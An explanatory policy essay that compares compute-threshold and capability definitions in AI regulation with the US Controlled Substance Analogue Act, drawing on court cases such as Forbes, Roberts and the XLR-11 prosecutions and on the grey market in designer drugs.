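# Defining Covered AI Models by Structure or by Capability: A Comparison with Drug Analogue Laws

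## What does it mean to define a regulated thing by structure or by function?

A law that restricts a technology can define what it covers by structure, meaning what the thing consists of or how someone built it, or by function, meaning what it does. Drug law has used both kinds of test for more than half a century. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) are much newer. Many of them define their subject by what a system can do or by the decisions it affects, but the rules aimed at the most powerful general-purpose models have come to rely on a single measurement, the amount of computation used to train a model. A chemist can alter a banned molecule and a programmer can alter a restricted model, and either altered version may fall outside the law's wording while doing much the same thing as the original. It is an open question whether the lessons of one field apply to the other, since there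 is no settled literature on the comparison and molecules and models differ in ways that could invalidate it.

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislators, starts from the premise that there is no single correct legal definition of AI, and that changing a few words can alter whom a law reaches. American drafters have also had less room for error since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended judges' practice of deferring to government agencies' readings of unclear statutes. As a result, an agency can no longer easily fix a clumsy definition later.

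### Molecules and schedules

A chemical structure describes which atoms a molecule contains, which of them bond to each other, and how they are arranged in space. Replacing one atom with another or enlarging a ring of atoms produces a different substance. Many drugs work by fitting into a receptor, a protein on a cell that sets off a response when a suitable molecule binds to it. Morphine and the much stronger synthetic drug fentanyl, for example, both act on the μ-opioid receptor. Changing a part of the molecule that matters little to the fit may leave the drug's effect the same, but changes elsewhere can improve or ruin the fit.

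In *Activation of the μ‐opioid receptor by alicyclic fentanyls*, Åstrand, Vikingsson and colleagues (2020) tested five fentanyl relatives, which differ in the size of one carbon ring, at eight concentrations each on cells carrying the human receptor. As the ring grew, the compounds went from potent, full activators of the receptor to weak ones that could produce only part of the response. The pharmacology paper *Antinociceptive Effect and Hyperalgesia of Fentanyl and Its Analogues* reports that, across the wider fentanyl family, some modifications raise painkilling potency, some lower it and others leave it about the same. Structurally similar drugs can even have opposite effects. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is structurally similar to morphine, as the R Street Institute (a US think tank) points out.

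The United States sorts controlled substances into five legal lists, called schedules, according to how strictly the law treats them. According to *Drug Scheduling*, a guide from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, a drug's schedule depends on whether it has an accepted medical use and on its potential for abuse. Heroin and LSD are in Schedule I, for drugs with high abuse potential and no accepted medical use. Fentanyl and cocaine are in Schedule II because doctors use them but the danger is still high. Officials therefore decide whether to list a drug by its function, but the resulting entry defines it by structure, so a prosecutor mostly has to prove which molecule was involved.

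### Models, weights and training compute

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls these numbers the parameters and their arrangement the architecture. Most of the parameters are weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection between two nodes in a network. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer (*International AI Safety Report 2026*; Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). During training, developers run huge amounts of data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors.

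The closest thing a model has to a molecular structure is its architecture and weights together, since two models with the same architecture but different weights may have quite different abilities. The analogy is loose, because a chemist who sees a new chemical relative of fentanyl can make an informed guess about what it does, while Bengio and colleagues note that even a model's developers often find it hard to predict which capabilities will appear and why.

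Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. It is a total and has nothing to do with speed: one Nvidia A100 chip running flat out for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, by Heim and Koessler's reckoning. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

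training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which developers cut their text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, show where the six comes from. Passing one token forward through the network costs about two operations per parameter, in essence a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the network to find out how each weight should change costs about twice as much, so four more. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

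6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

About 33,000 A100 chips running at their theoretical peak would take a week to do that. Real training runs reach 20 to 60 percent of the peak, so they would need considerably more chips or more time.

The formula is crude but fairly accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. It needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. The European Commission's guidance to developers (2025) gives the same formula for large transformer models and allows an error of 30 percent. The model in the example would stay under the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP even if its developer had underestimated its compute by 30 percent.

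Few people train a large model from scratch, so the law also has to deal with people who start from someone else's. The most common method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on extra data to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. Heim and Koessler estimate that this usually takes around 1 percent of the compute used in the original training run, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20 percent for the later training that gave DeepSeek's R1 model its reasoning skills. In distillation, a "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student can have a different architecture and far fewer weights, so it is closer to a drug with a similar effect than to one with a similar structure.

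Both routes are easier when the original model is open-weight, meaning its developer has let anyone download the weights. Anyone with the weights can run, copy and fine-tune the model without asking the developer. With a closed model, outsiders get only the model's answers, but these can be enough for distillation.

### Five ways to say what a law covers

Drafters in either field have roughly five options.

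1. They can write a named list. The US drug schedules are mostly this, and a law could name particular AI models or developers in the same way. Whatever is missing from the list is outside the law until someone adds it.
2. They can cover whatever is sufficiently like a listed thing. The US Analogue Act of 1986 does so for drugs. California nearly did it for AI. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, record that an early draft of the state's bill SB 1047 would have reached models whose training compute gave reason to expect "similar or greater performance" compared with models trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024.
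3. They can set a limit on a measured input or quantity. A product with less than 90 milligrams of codeine per dose belongs in Schedule III, and a cough preparation with less than 200 milligrams per 100 millilitres in Schedule V. In AI law the usual limit is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Adams and colleagues compare it to the EU's Digital Services Act, which singles out very large online platforms by counting users, with the line at 45 million a month.
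4. They can cover an effect or a capability, such as any substance that alters the mind or any model that can do a certain dangerous task.
5. They can cover whatever descends from a named thing. US tobacco law applies to products that manufacturers make or derive from tobacco. The final text of SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, had a category for copies of a covered model (a model to which the law's duties apply), and it took in copies that someone had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations.

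Laws freely mix structural and functional criteria. A 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, combined a capability test with a minimum size. It defined its main target as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. That definition survives in the *Glossary* of NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department.

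Compute thresholds are structural in the broad sense, because they concern how a developer built the model. But a threshold measures an input, the computation used in training, so a regulator can apply it without comparing the model with others or testing what it can do. Two models trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP each would both exceed a 10^25 threshold, though they may have little in common in design or skill. A model just under the threshold may be able to do everything that a model just over it can.

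Limits on codeine content are the closest parallel in drug law to training compute thresholds, but not a close one. Training compute is an input to making a model, somewhat like the electricity a factory uses to make a pill. A laboratory can measure the codeine in a bottle, but nobody can read training compute directly off a finished set of weights, so a regulator has to rely on the developer's records or infer it from chips and performance.

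Regulators might define covered models by compute mainly because it tends to rise with capability and is easier to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, describes compute as relatively easy to measure but less closely tied to risk than capability, which is itself an imperfect guide. Heim and Koessler conclude, rightly it seems, that regulators should use a compute threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, and should generally not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

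### Covering too much, covering too little, and giving notice

Any of these tests can cover too many cases or too few. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) calls a definition over-inclusive if it includes cases that do not need regulating given the law's aim, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do.

Naloxegol, a medicine for constipation caused by opioids, shows the first fault in drug law. It was in Schedule II, alongside fentanyl, until January 2015. In the notice that removed it, *Drug Enforcement Administration January 23, 2015* (Justia, 2015), the DEA explained that naloxegol had been listed because chemists can derive it from opium alkaloids, the natural compounds of the opium poppy. It therefore met the descent test. Naloxone was also in Schedule II until September 1971, according to the DEA's *Scheduling Actions*. For AI, Schuett gives the example of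 a game-playing program, which meets many definitions of AI as a system that achieves goals but hardly needs regulation.

Nicotine regulation is an example of the second fault. Around 2021 companies began selling products with synthetic nicotine, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over them until Congress widened the definition of a tobacco product in 2022. Some products now contain nicotine analogues, which are different molecules that mimic nicotine's effects, and the R Street Institute reports that the FDA has minimal oversight of these products. Schuett's paper gives the AI example of a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. If the law defines AI as a system that achieves its goals, it does not cover this car, even though the car is dangerous because it fails to achieve them.

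Lowering a compute threshold usually covers more risky models but also more harmless ones, and raising it excludes more of both. Heim and Koessler stress how uncertain the risk is at any given level of compute.

A definition must be accurate and must also let people tell in advance whether the law applies to them. Otherwise they cannot obey it, and punishing them for a wrong guess would be unfair. Schuett traces this requirement to the European Union's principle of legal certainty, which obliges lawmakers to let people know precisely what their duties are, and to the vagueness doctrine in the United States. Under that doctrine, the Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning".

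Of these options, a named list gives the clearest warning of what is regulated. A compute threshold also gives good warning, because developers plan the size of a training run beforehand. Erben and colleagues think a company would typically know one to three weeks before the final run begins that its model will cross the threshold. A capability definition gives less warning, because a developer can test for capability properly only after training the model. Under a similarity standard, a chemist may know the exact structure of a new compound and still not know whether a court will find it similar enough to a listed substance.

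## How does the US Analogue Act decide that one chemical is close enough to another?

Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act in 1986 in response to designer drugs, which are new molecules that chemists make to imitate banned ones. The Act defines analogues rather than listing them, and in each prosecution a jury decides, long after the sale, whether the substance meets the definition.

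### What the Act covers

Section 802(32) of title 21 of the US Code defines a "controlled substance analogue". The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that sits in New York, quoted the definition in full in a 2004 opinion, FindLaw's *United States of America v. Todd Kelly Roberts*. It has three limbs:

1. The substance has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
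2. It stimulates or depresses the central nervous system, or causes hallucinations, to a degree "substantially similar to or greater than" a Schedule I or II drug.
3. A particular person represents or intends it to have such an effect.

Because the Act includes the words "or greater", a seller cannot argue that a product is too strong to count as similar. The part of the test on claimed effects depends on the person as well as the molecule, so the same powder might be an analogue when a dealer promises a heroin-like high but not when a laboratory stocks it.

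Section 813 treats an analogue as a Schedule I drug "to the extent intended for human consumption", as quoted in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano, 2024). A close relative of fentanyl, which is in Schedule II, is therefore treated more strictly than fentanyl itself. A close relative of a Schedule III drug is not covered unless it also resembles something in Schedule I or II.

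The Act covers analogues only when they are intended for human consumption, because many chemicals have ordinary uses. 1,4-butanediol, for example, is an industrial solvent that also puts people into a deep sleep. A factory can use it freely, but a shop that sells it for drinking may be selling an analogue. This condition is also why some sellers print "not for human consumption" on the packet.

The Act's definition of a controlled substance analogue excludes drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration and substances already on a schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. McCray and Criminal Sentences for Fentanyl Analogue Offenses* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. A separate sentencing law sets a five-year minimum for 40 grams of a fentanyl mixture, or for only 10 grams if the drug is an "analogue of" fentanyl. In 2018, a defendant named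 McCray, who was charged with selling butyryl fentanyl, argued that the drug could not be a controlled substance analogue because it was already in Schedule I. The court agreed, but held that the drug was still an "analogue of" fentanyl because the sentencing law uses the word in its ordinary sense. The judge acknowledged that this might seem counterintuitive.

### Whether one limb is enough

The statute separates its criteria with semicolons and puts "or" before the last, so on a literal reading a chemical needs to meet only one. Caffeine in a large enough dose might then qualify on its stimulant effect alone, and baking soda might qualify if someone passes it off as cocaine. If the structure criterion is required, the prosecution must prove both a similar structure and a similar effect, actual or claimed.

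Prosecutors in *Roberts* argued that "or" should join the structure and effect tests, and lost. The trial judge thought the grammar was ambiguous, because the "which" that opens the effect clauses could refer to "chemical structure" instead of "substance". The judge therefore turned to the Act's purpose and history, which favoured "and". The Third and Eighth Circuits had reached or would soon reach the same answer. The Fifth Circuit had stated the test with "or" in 1990, without discussing it, and the Eleventh declined to choose in 2002. The government has since repeatedly conceded the point, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *USA v. Galecki* (2023), so today's rule rests partly on a concession by prosecutors. The Congressional Research Service still used "or" in its January 2025 briefing, which makes the Act seem far broader than most courts have held it to be.

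If "or" joined the Act's structure and effect requirements, the Act would contain a purely functional test covering any sufficiently strong mind-altering substance, whatever its chemistry. Joining them with "and" makes the Act narrower than either a structural or a functional test alone. The early draft of California's SB 1047 had no equivalent of the structure requirement, since its test depended on a model's expected performance regardless of how closely its design resembled another's.

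### Forbes: a court that could not tell

One of the first courts to examine the definition closely refused to apply it. Prosecutors in Colorado had charged a group of defendants with distributing alphaethyltryptamine, or AET. According to a DEA notice reproduced on the drug-information site Erowid, the drug company Upjohn sold AET as an antidepressant in 1961 but withdrew it in less than a year, after it was linked to a dangerous loss of white blood cells.

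The prosecution compared AET with DMT and DET, two Schedule I hallucinogens. All three are tryptamines, which have a double ring called an indole and a short carbon chain carrying a nitrogen atom. Three differences told against the prosecution:

- AET is a primary amine, meaning that its nitrogen bonds to one carbon atom, while DMT and DET are tertiary amines, in which the nitrogen bonds to three.
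- Chemists cannot make AET from DMT or DET.
- The stimulant or hallucinogenic effects of AET were not substantially similar to those of the other two.

Only the point about nitrogen is strictly about structure. The others concern how a chemist makes the molecule and what it does to a person, even though the dispute was over structure.

In *United States v. Forbes*, the judge (Babcock, 1992) also held the definition void for vagueness as applied to AET, since it gave "neither fair warning nor effective safeguards against arbitrary enforcement", and dismissed the case. Babcock's central reason was that reputable scientists disagreed even about the method for judging structural similarity, a point defence lawyers quoted three decades later (Felman, Yanes and Breslow, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). A seller therefore could not find out beforehand whether selling AET was a crime.

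The DEA had a simpler remedy, which was to list the drug. It listed AET as an emergency measure on 12 March 1993, less than four months after the hearing in *Forbes*, and permanently on 12 September 1994, according to Erowid's *AET Legal Status*. The permanent rule, in the Federal Register (1994), describes AET as "structurally similar" to DMT and DET. That description is hard to reconcile with the evidence that had defeated the prosecution, but the similarity no longer mattered to future defendants, because prosecutors don't have to prove that a listed drug resembles another drug.

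### The rulings that went the other way

No federal appeals court had followed Babcock by October 2024, when Prelogar and colleagues listed decisions from seven circuits rejecting vagueness challenges. In one of them, a 1996 opinion available on Justia, the Eleventh Circuit rejected an argument that relied directly on *Forbes*.

The Virginia case *United States v. Klecker* comes closest to the facts of *Forbes*. The substances included two more tryptamines, 5-MeO-DiPT ("Foxy") and alpha-methyltryptamine, or AMT (Morgan (2002)). AMT is one carbon atom smaller than AET. The judge's *Opinion and Order* found the Act neither vague on its face nor vague as applied to either drug. By 2002, the standard was easier to apply to this family of drugs than it had been in *Forbes*, but only because AET had been in Schedule I for nine years, which gave anyone wondering about AMT a much closer listed drug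 to compare it with.

In *Klecker*, the Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction even though it accepted that experts can disagree about whether two molecules have substantially similar structures. In *United States of America v. Justin Larson* (FindLaw, 2018), an expert had compared fentanyl with two related chemicals using flat diagrams of the molecules, and the same court found no obvious error in that method. The judges said the question of whether the Act is too vague on its face might deserve an answer in another case, because Larson had not raised it at trial.

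*Roberts* has the fullest discussion of the chemistry. The case compared 1,4-butanediol with GHB, a depressant listed in Schedule I. Experts for both sides agreed on the facts. Where GHB has one particular oxygen atom, 1,4-butanediol has two hydrogen atoms. This small difference is in a functional group, a part of a molecule that strongly affects its properties. It makes 1,4-butanediol an alcohol and GHB an acid. The carbon chain is straight in one and folded in the other. But after someone swallows 1,4-butanediol, the body converts it into GHB in two steps.

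The experts drew opposite conclusions. Two chemistry professors for the defence argued that chemists put alcohols and acids in fundamentally different categories. The DEA's chemist answered that functional groups concern a molecule's properties, not its structure, and pointed out that the diagrams looked alike. The trial judge dismissed the charges, reasoning that an ordinary person could not know the law if chemists could not agree on a method.

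The Second Circuit reinstated them. It did not accept that a two-atom difference is always small enough, because two atoms could matter a great deal in another molecule. It also doubted that turning into a controlled drug inside the body is enough by itself, because a substance that has become GHB is identical to GHB rather than similar to it. But it held that the two-atom difference and the conversion into GHB together made the similarity plain, regardless of what the experts thought. This is a sensible answer for 1,4-butanediol, but it gives little guidance on a substance that resembles a listed drug but does not turn into one.

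In 2019, the Second Circuit decided the case of Brett Lawton, who had pleaded guilty over α-PVP, a stimulant that resembles the listed drug MDPV but does not become MDPV in the body. Lawton argued that *Roberts* required both visual similarity and conversion. The court disagreed, holding that similarity is a question of fact for the jury and that the Act does not require any particular kind of evidence (FindLaw's *United States of America v. Brett Lawton*).

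### What a seller has to know

In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court settled what a defendant must know before a jury can convict. As the Ninth Circuit sets out the ruling, prosecutors can prove knowledge in either of two ways:

- The defendant knew that the substance was controlled, whether by listing or through the Analogue Act, even without knowing which substance it was.
- The defendant knew the specific substance and the features that make it an analogue, even without knowing that the Act existed.

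A courier who knows that a parcel contains an illegal drug, but not which one, is guilty by the first route. Under the second, someone who has never heard of the Act may still be guilty, such as a chemist who knows a compound's structure and effect.

Direct evidence of the first kind of knowledge could be a past arrest that put the defendant on notice that the substance was controlled. Prosecutors can also use circumstantial evidence. The Supreme Court's examples included concealment, evasive behaviour towards police, and knowing that a product gives a high like that of a controlled drug.

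The knowledge requirement in *McFadden* answers much of the vagueness objection, because a shopkeeper who believes a packet is incense is not guilty. The Supreme Court said that such a requirement eases vagueness concerns and limits prosecutors' discretion.

The knowledge requirement helps less with the second route. If a compound is an analogue because it is substantially similar to a listed drug, and competent chemists disagree about whether it is similar enough, it is unclear what a defendant would have to know. Someone who has studied the molecule closely may even be at greater legal risk than someone who has not. The Supreme Court remarked that if the similarity test were indeterminate, the stricter knowledge rule that McFadden wanted would not fix that.

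### XLR-11 and its juries

The most thorough recent test of these rules was a case about "spice", plant material treated with synthetic cannabinoids. Benjamin Galecki and Burton Ritchie ran a Florida company, Zencense, that sold spice containing a compound called XLR-11. Prosecutors said XLR-11 was an analogue of JWH-018, an earlier spice ingredient that had been on Schedule I since March 2011. The sales took place before July 2012, and the DEA did not list XLR-11 until 2013.

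JWH-018 and XLR-11 share a core called an acylindole but differ in two places. JWH-018 has a flat double ring, called a naphthyl group, where XLR-11 has a three-carbon ring with four methyl groups attached. XLR-11 also has a fluorine atom on its tail.

The prosecution's chemist, Greg Endres, told the jury that the core had the same atoms in the same places, and that the change of ring did not matter enough because the part it replaced was not needed for binding to cannabinoid receptors. A pharmacologist, Jordan Trecki, testified that XLR-11 worked at least as well as JWH-018. Trecki explained that a small structural change sometimes makes a drug stop working, which pharmacologists call an activity cliff, but that this had not happened with XLR-11.

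The defence called Gregory Dudley, who chaired a university chemistry department and said the change of ring was significant. It also called Arthur Berrier, a former DEA research chemist who had told the agency while working there that the structures were substantially different. Felman and colleagues, who represented Galecki and Ritchie in the Supreme Court, report that Endres agreed under questioning that "substantially similar" has no standard scientific definition, that judging it is subjective, and that chemists who disagreed with him were being reasonable. This is an advocates' account, but the government did not deny those admissions in its reply brief.

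In closing, the prosecutor told jurors that the chemistry was for them, not the chemists, to decide. The judge instructed them that "substantially similar" had its everyday meaning. The jurors convicted, and each man received 20 years, the minimum for running a continuing criminal enterprise. At sentencing, the judge expressed serious concern that a seller may not know he is breaking the law until a jury decides that the product is an analogue.

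Juries have reached different verdicts in cases over the same chemical. A Texas jury acquitted a retailer of all Analogue Act charges over Zencense products containing XLR-11, according to Felman and colleagues. In a case the Ninth Circuit (2020) heard, another jury convicted a defendant named Way over the same molecule, there called 5-F-UR-144. The jury that convicted Galecki and Ritchie over XLR-11 acquitted them over AM-2201, even though AM-2201 is JWH-018 with a fluorine atom on the tail and so looks closer to JWH-018 in structure than XLR-11 does. Juries do not give reasons, and any of these acquittals may have depended on what the defendants knew. Still, a careful seller in 2012 could not have predicted these verdicts from the chemistry.

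The Ninth Circuit readily found sufficient evidence of knowledge. Zencense kept secret storage units in case of seizures, imported XLR-11 under false labels, and switched ingredients each time the government listed one. An employee testified that "we were just staying one step ahead of legality". A lawyer and a chemist could have testified that they had advised the defendants that XLR-11 was not an analogue, but both planned to invoke their right to silence. Prosecutors declined to give them immunity, and the appeals court held that the trial judge did not have to require it.

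The Ninth Circuit also offered one way to prove structural similarity, while leaving room for others. Prosecutors can show that the two molecules share a significant core and that the remaining differences do not materially change the substance's "relevant characteristics". For XLR-11, these were how the compound binds to receptors and how long it stays in the body.

### Gorsuch's doubts and the petition

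In 2015 Neil Gorsuch, then a Tenth Circuit judge and now a Supreme Court justice, warned against mixing structure and effect. In *United States v. Makkar*, the trial judge had told jurors that they could infer the defendants' knowledge of similar structure from their knowledge of similar effects. Gorsuch's opinion held that this was plainly wrong, because a similar effect is no evidence of a similar structure. Morphine and fentanyl, for example, act on the same receptor but have quite different structures. Gorsuch also called the meaning of "substantially similar" an open question for both structure and effect. The court did not decide whether the Act was too vague, because the case did not require it to.

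Felman and colleagues built on those doubts when they asked the Supreme Court to hear the XLR-11 case. They argued that "substantially similar" has no scientific meaning, and that asking chemists to apply it is like asking a mathematician whether 3 is substantially similar to 4. They named professors at six universities who did not think XLR-11 was an analogue, and argued that anyone who took expert advice before selling it would therefore probably have guessed wrong. They also said that the government does not publish a list of the substances it regards as analogues. They accused the Ninth Circuit of merging the structure limb into the effect limb, because the indole at the centre of both molecules is common in medicines and in nature.

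Prelogar and colleagues replied that the law is full of questions of degree and that juries routinely weigh conflicting expert testimony. They cited the American Chemical Society, which assured Congress while it was considering the Act that the phrase is meaningful to scientists. They answered the claim that the limbs had been merged by pointing out that the Ninth Circuit still required the molecules to share atoms and bonds, and that the jury never received an instruction like the one in *Makkar*. They also argued that people who deliberately act close to the limits of the law take the risk of breaking it.

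The government is more persuasive about these particular defendants, who acted as if they expected a raid. The petition is more persuasive about the Ninth Circuit's method, which requires a shared core but then lets the drug's behaviour in the body largely decide whether the remaining structural differences count.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 12 November 2024. It gave no reasons and noted no dissent (Supreme Court's *Order List* (2024)). A refusal to hear a case is not a ruling that the lower court was right, so the vagueness question remains formally open in the Supreme Court.

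### Putting a number on similarity

An obvious way out would be to replace the experts with a score. Chemists already use such scores to search databases for related molecules. A common one, the Tanimoto coefficient, starts with a checklist of structural features, called a fingerprint, which software marks as present or absent in each molecule. If one molecule has *a* of the features, the other has *b*, and they have *c* in common, then

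T = c / (a + b − c)

The result runs from 0, for no shared features, to 1, for identical fingerprints.

The difficult part is choosing the checklist. Two tiny checklists, invented here for illustration, give different scores for GHB and 1,4-butanediol. The first lists a chain of four carbons, a carbon–carbon bond, a single carbon–oxygen bond and an oxygen–hydrogen bond. Both molecules have all four features, so T = 4 / (4 + 4 − 4) = 1. The second lists an alcohol group and an acid group. GHB has both and 1,4-butanediol has only the alcohol, so T = 1 / (2 + 1 − 1) = 0.5. In *Roberts*, the DEA's chemist in effect argued for something like the first checklist and the defence professors for the second. Real fingerprints use hundreds or thousands of features, which makes such extreme swings less likely, but someone still has to choose the features.

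Someone would also have to choose the similarity score that counts as "substantial", and that threshold can't be derived from chemistry. A high score wouldn't guarantee a similar effect either, because of activity cliffs, where a small change in structure causes a large change in a compound's activity.

Felman and colleagues describe a group of independent scientists who tried to establish how to evaluate analogues, but disbanded because they could not agree on what makes one compound substantially similar to another. Under current law, a jury could disregard even an agreed score, because it would be only one more piece of evidence. In a footnote to *Roberts*, the Second Circuit regretted that Congress had not listed the known analogues and let an official add to the list, since that would have given the public clear notice.

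## Why does a grey market survive beside an analogue ban?

A grey market is open trade in products that may be illegal but whose status is unsettled or rarely enforced. Congress meant the Analogue Act to stop this kind of trade in designer drugs, but 26 years later American shops and websites were still selling them as "bath salts" and "herbal incense". It is tempting to blame the wording of the Act, but a product can stay on sale for several reasons, and they are easy to confuse:

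- **A gap in definition.** The law's wording does not reach the substance. King, Nutt and colleagues, in *Analogue controls*, a 2012 briefing for the UK Drug Policy Commission and another expert group, give the example of the hallucinogenic plant *Salvia divinorum*. Its active ingredient is unlike any controlled drug, so it cannot be an analogue of one.
- **A gap in proof.** The wording does reach the substance, but prosecutors would struggle to show this in court, or to show what the seller knew and intended.
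- **A gap in enforcement.** Prosecutors could prove the case but nobody brings it, because nobody has noticed the sale or because other cases come first. Someone who quietly runs a restricted AI model under a new name may benefit from the same kind of gap.

Widening a ban's definition helps only with products that fell outside it. Making the definition more precise can also make proof easier, but a shop that no investigator visits will go on selling either way. In Britain, researchers bought 24 "legal high" products from websites after the government banned mephedrone and related stimulants. According to Stackhouse's 2012 law review article *Regulators in Wackyland*, 70 percent of them contained at least one of the newly banned drugs. The law plainly covered those products, and a laboratory could identify the drugs in them.

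### Bromo-DragonFLY

In April 2011 Cody Weddle, a 20-year-old student in Oklahoma, ordered a hallucinogen called 2C-E online and sold it to friends for a party. All eight people who took it were hospitalized, and two died. Tests later showed that the drug was actually Bromo-DragonFLY, an extremely potent hallucinogen whose effects can last three days.

Both molecules have a six-carbon ring with oxygen atoms on opposite sides and a short chain that carries a nitrogen atom. In Bromo-DragonFLY, the oxygen atoms are also part of two extra rings. Chemists could easily disagree about whether the structures are "substantially similar", as they did about GHB and 1,4-butanediol.

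Most of the news coverage and legislation focused on 2C-E. Minnesota banned 2C-E and a close relative, legislators in New York and Pennsylvania introduced bills against it, and Congress put it in Schedule I in 2012. Oklahoma had controlled it since 2008, though few people knew. Stackhouse notes that legislators did not add Bromo-DragonFLY to the 2C-E bills, even though it was the drug that had killed people at the party. In September 2012, "research chemical" suppliers were still selling Bromo-DragonFLY online.

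The bans on 2C-E did not cover Bromo-DragonFLY, but the federal Analogue Act may well have. Oklahoma also had a broader law, which required a similar effect but not a similar structure. Sellers were protected mainly because cases under these laws were hard to prove and unlikely to be brought. Weddle pleaded no contest to two counts of second-degree murder and received ten years in prison, but the drug stayed on the market.

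### Each jury starts again

A conviction under the Analogue Act does not add the substance to a schedule. In *Statement of Richard Hartunian* (2016), the chief federal prosecutor for northern New York told a Senate committee that at least ten prosecutors' offices had used DEA experts to prove that the spice ingredient AM-2201 was an analogue of JWH-018. Congress added AM-2201 to a schedule in 2012, so prosecutors no longer had to prove this. Manufacturers then moved to UR-144, and at least eleven offices had to call experts to prove that it was an analogue too.

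King and colleagues point out that one court's decision about a substance may not bind another, so courts can reach different conclusions about the same chemical, as juries did over XLR-11. The chemistry can also come up again after a conviction, because the judge has to decide which listed drug the substance most resembles if the sentencing guidelines give no figure for it.

Analogue prosecutions take time. In Phoenix, the federal trial of Michael Lane for making and selling analogue stimulants ran from 25 June to 19 July 2013 (DEA, 2013). *Ending the Creation of "Legal" Synthetic Drugs* (Brisson, 2020) argues that a prosecutor could handle several ordinary drug cases in the time one analogue case takes. Uncertainty about the result adds to the burden, because defendants who think they might win have less reason to plead guilty. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling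 of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) reports that the Justice Department has found analogue cases slow and expensive, with inconsistent results from one jury to the next.

Proving the drug's effect can be as hard as proving its structure. King and colleagues note that a new drug often has no published research behind it, so the only evidence may be users' anecdotes. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025) points out that some drugs have unpredictable effects, or combine the effects of several classes, and may not meet the Act's criteria at all.

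### "Not for human consumption"

The Act's human-consumption requirement has shaped how sellers label their products. In the late 1990s websites began offering hallucinogens as "research chemicals". Later sellers preferred "bath salts", "plant food" and "glass cleaner", usually with a warning not to consume the product. Hartunian thought sellers used these labels to set up a "lack of knowledge" defence. To avoid conviction, a seller only has to raise a reasonable doubt about what they intended.

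The labels are not very believable. Many of the drugs in bath salts irritate the skin, and synthetic cannabinoids have no smell, which makes them useless as incense. Stackhouse thinks that by 2012 a prominent "not for human consumption" warning had become a way of telling customers the product was a drug.

Prosecutors have often overcome the labels when they had other evidence. In 2004 the DEA's Operation Web Tryp led to ten arrests and the seizure of five research-chemical websites. The operators had advertised alongside news articles about drug use and discussed taking the products in emails with customers. Zencense, the company in the XLR-11 case, told staff to call its flavours "aromas", but Prelogar and colleagues note that it sold to smoke shops at about 90 times the price of ordinary potpourri. When a DEA agent asked Burton Ritchie, one of the owners, whether he knew that people smoked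 it, he said he didn't know what they did with it and didn't want to know.

This evidence is harder to collect from those higher up the supply chain. An undercover buyer can record a shop assistant explaining how much to smoke, but a manufacturer or wholesaler may never have that conversation with anyone. Hartunian acknowledged that some of the more important targets escape prosecution for this reason.

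Congress dealt with part of the problem in October 2018. The U.S. Code's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues* now provides that a lack of marketing or labelling for human consumption is not enough to show that a product was not meant for it. Courts may also consider whether the product is useful for its advertised purpose, how its price compares with that of the product it is sold as, and whether the defendant should have known that people would take it. All of these factors would count against Zencense's potpourri. The amendment makes intent easier to prove, but prosecutors still have to prove similar structure at every trial.

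### Detection, control and the next substance

New drugs continue to arrive quickly. The European Union's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), recorded 50 new psychoactive substances in 2025, about one a week, and now monitors 1,050. In 2011 its predecessor recorded 49, and the total since 1997 was by then a little over 200. These figures count substances, not amounts sold, so a drug found in a single packet counts as much as one found by the tonne. The problem is not unique to American law, since they come from Europe, where King and colleagues knew of no country with an analogue law in 2012.

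Authorities have to find a new substance, identify it and gather evidence of harm before they can list it. Synthetic cannabinoids appeared in the United States in 2008, but the DEA didn't list any until March 2011, when it listed five. British government advisers had identified 171 of them by 2009.

The DEA can list a drug temporarily if it finds an imminent danger to the public. It must give 30 days' notice and consider the drug's history of abuse, the extent of that abuse and the risk to public health. The listing lasts up to two years and can be extended for a third. A permanent listing requires a scientific evaluation from the Food and Drug Administration and public comment, and can take years.

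Advance notice of a ban is fair to honest businesses, but it also lets other sellers know when to change their stock. For the five cannabinoids, about five months passed between the notice and the final order. Felman and colleagues report that the industry replaced JWH-018 with AM-2201 before the ban took effect, then brought in XLR-11 and UR-144 as a ban on AM-2201 approached. Hartunian describes a supplier in China, Wei Zhang, who followed the scheduling process and changed his inventory to match. A federal court in Florida sentenced him to 50 months in prison.

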